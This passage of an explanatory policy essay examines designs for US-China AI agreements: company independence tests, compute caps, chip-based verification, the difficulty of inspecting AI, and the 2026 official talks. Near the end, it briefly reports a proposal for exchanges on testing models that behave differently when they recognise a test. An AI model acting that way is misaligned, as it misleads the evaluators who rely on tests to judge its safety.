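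Suppose that the San Francisco company passes the independence test and the Hangzhou company fails. The San Francisco company may then refuse and raise the alarm if Washington orders a breach, but nobody in Hangzhou has the standing to do the same if Beijing orders one. The design would therefore give China an extra warning of American cheating, with no equivalent for the United States. American officials might object to that at least as strongly as Chinese officials object to second-class status for their companies.

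There is also no obvious body to run the test. A joint American and Chinese panel would probably deadlock, and neither government would accept the other's verdict. The result could also quickly go out of date, as Anthropic's position partly did when the June export order arrived. Testing the home state's conduct might work better than testing the company's character. For example, a company could qualify if its government gave it an enforceable right to disclose any order that conflicts with the agreement. Companies in either country could meet that condition if their governments changed the law.

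Passing should not bring lighter inspection, because a test of refusal says very little about evasion.

### What inspectors could measure

All four designs depend on somebody noticing the forbidden run. Most proposals start with the chips, because training a leading model takes a great many of them. The arithmetic is simple:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds.

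A site with 400,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, would reach the cap of 10²⁷ operations in about 72 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, it would draw around 560 megawatts, more than half the output of a typical large nuclear reactor. That would be hard to hide from satellites and electricity records. A secret site with a tenth of the chips would need about two years to reach the cap.

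*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares ten ways to check compliance. Some, such as satellite images, customs data, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, need no permission from the other side. Others require visits to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. A third kind relies on the chips, which could report their location or activity.

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the company would keep a record of every large training run. Without having to take the model away, inspectors would take a sample of chips, check that the fingerprints matched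 a declared run, and repeat small pieces of the training to confirm that the record was genuine. They would also need a register of who owns the chips, so that a company could not train on chips it had never declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that states could eventually combine six largely independent checks: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. It adds that much of the technology still has to be built and tested against determined cheats.

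AI is in some ways much harder to inspect than chemicals or plutonium:

- **Copying.** A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Nobody can duplicate 8 kilograms of plutonium by plugging in a cable. A cap on training is therefore easier to check than a rule about who may hold a finished model.
- **Traces.** Uranium particles can cling to surfaces for years, which is why IAEA inspectors take swabs. An operator can delete training records in minutes, so the 108 hours that a host can take over a challenge inspection would be far too long.
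- **Progress.** Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. After two years at that rate, the secret site in the example could match the original 10²⁷-operation model in about three months while staying well under the cap.

The supply of chips is also becoming harder to monitor. Foreign records cover what foreign companies sell to China. But according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 chip because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. A register of Chinese-made chips would need access to Chinese factories, which only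 the Chinese government can give.

### Why independence still matters

If a chip's records show more operations than an agreement allows, inspectors have the same evidence whether a minister or an ambitious manager gave the order. The better the inspection, the less important it is to know who really runs a company.

Let *d* be the chance that inspectors detect a forbidden run, and *w* the chance that the company refuses the order and warns the others. If the two are independent, the chance that the other parties learn of the order is

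1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *w*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *w* is 0 in Hangzhou and 0.4 in San Francisco. If inspectors catch half of all forbidden runs, the other parties learn of the order 50 per cent of the time in Hangzhou and 70 per cent in San Francisco. If inspectors catch nine in ten, the figures are 90 and 94 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4.

The example probably understates the remaining problem, because *d* depends partly on how independent the company is. Inspectors interview staff, and an engineer who fears detention for leaking a state secret will tell them less. The home state also controls visas, escorts and the list of sites, and it can protect a secret data centre far better than a company could alone.

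This makes the states-only and countersigned designs look more practical than the others for the United States and China. Both put the duty on the government that can open the data centres. Countersigned pledges add a small chance of an early warning, but they require a promise that neither government has shown any sign of making.

### The official talks

The American and Chinese governments are at a much earlier stage than any of these designs would require. By early December 2026 they had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but had not publicly agreed to any limit on training or any inspections. No company is known to be taking part in the talks.

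Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) cites one unnamed source who said that the United States had raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI. This idea was close to the companies-only design, but the public statements since then describe arrangements between the two governments.

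Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. His proposal left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

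Three days after the New York meeting, Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei suggested starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. Even the head of a leading AI company was asking for something close to the states-only design. The next day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI under human control.

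At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which mention the two countries but no companies. On 17 November it was still unclear who would staff the channel, which incidents would count and what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the Hangzhou company exceeded a training cap on an official's orders, the Chinese government would have to report its own violation.

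The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions or companies.

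American officials have said more than Chinese officials about private companies' part in the dialogue. In May Bessent said that the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and called them "very good partners", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports that the three companies also planned to attend an August meeting about voluntary safety tests, but that meeting concerned a domestic framework. The companies may still affect the talks indirectly. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and American officials presumably learn much of what they know about testing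 from the companies. After Shenzhen he described American laboratories as competitors who needed to keep their lead, not as possible signatories. The Chinese statements on the dialogue give no role to DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company.

At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on topics such as how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. These exchanges would not require binding restraints. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings thought that an official dialogue was still important as a "green light from the top in China". Chinese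 companies may need that signal before their engineers can discuss testing with American rivals.
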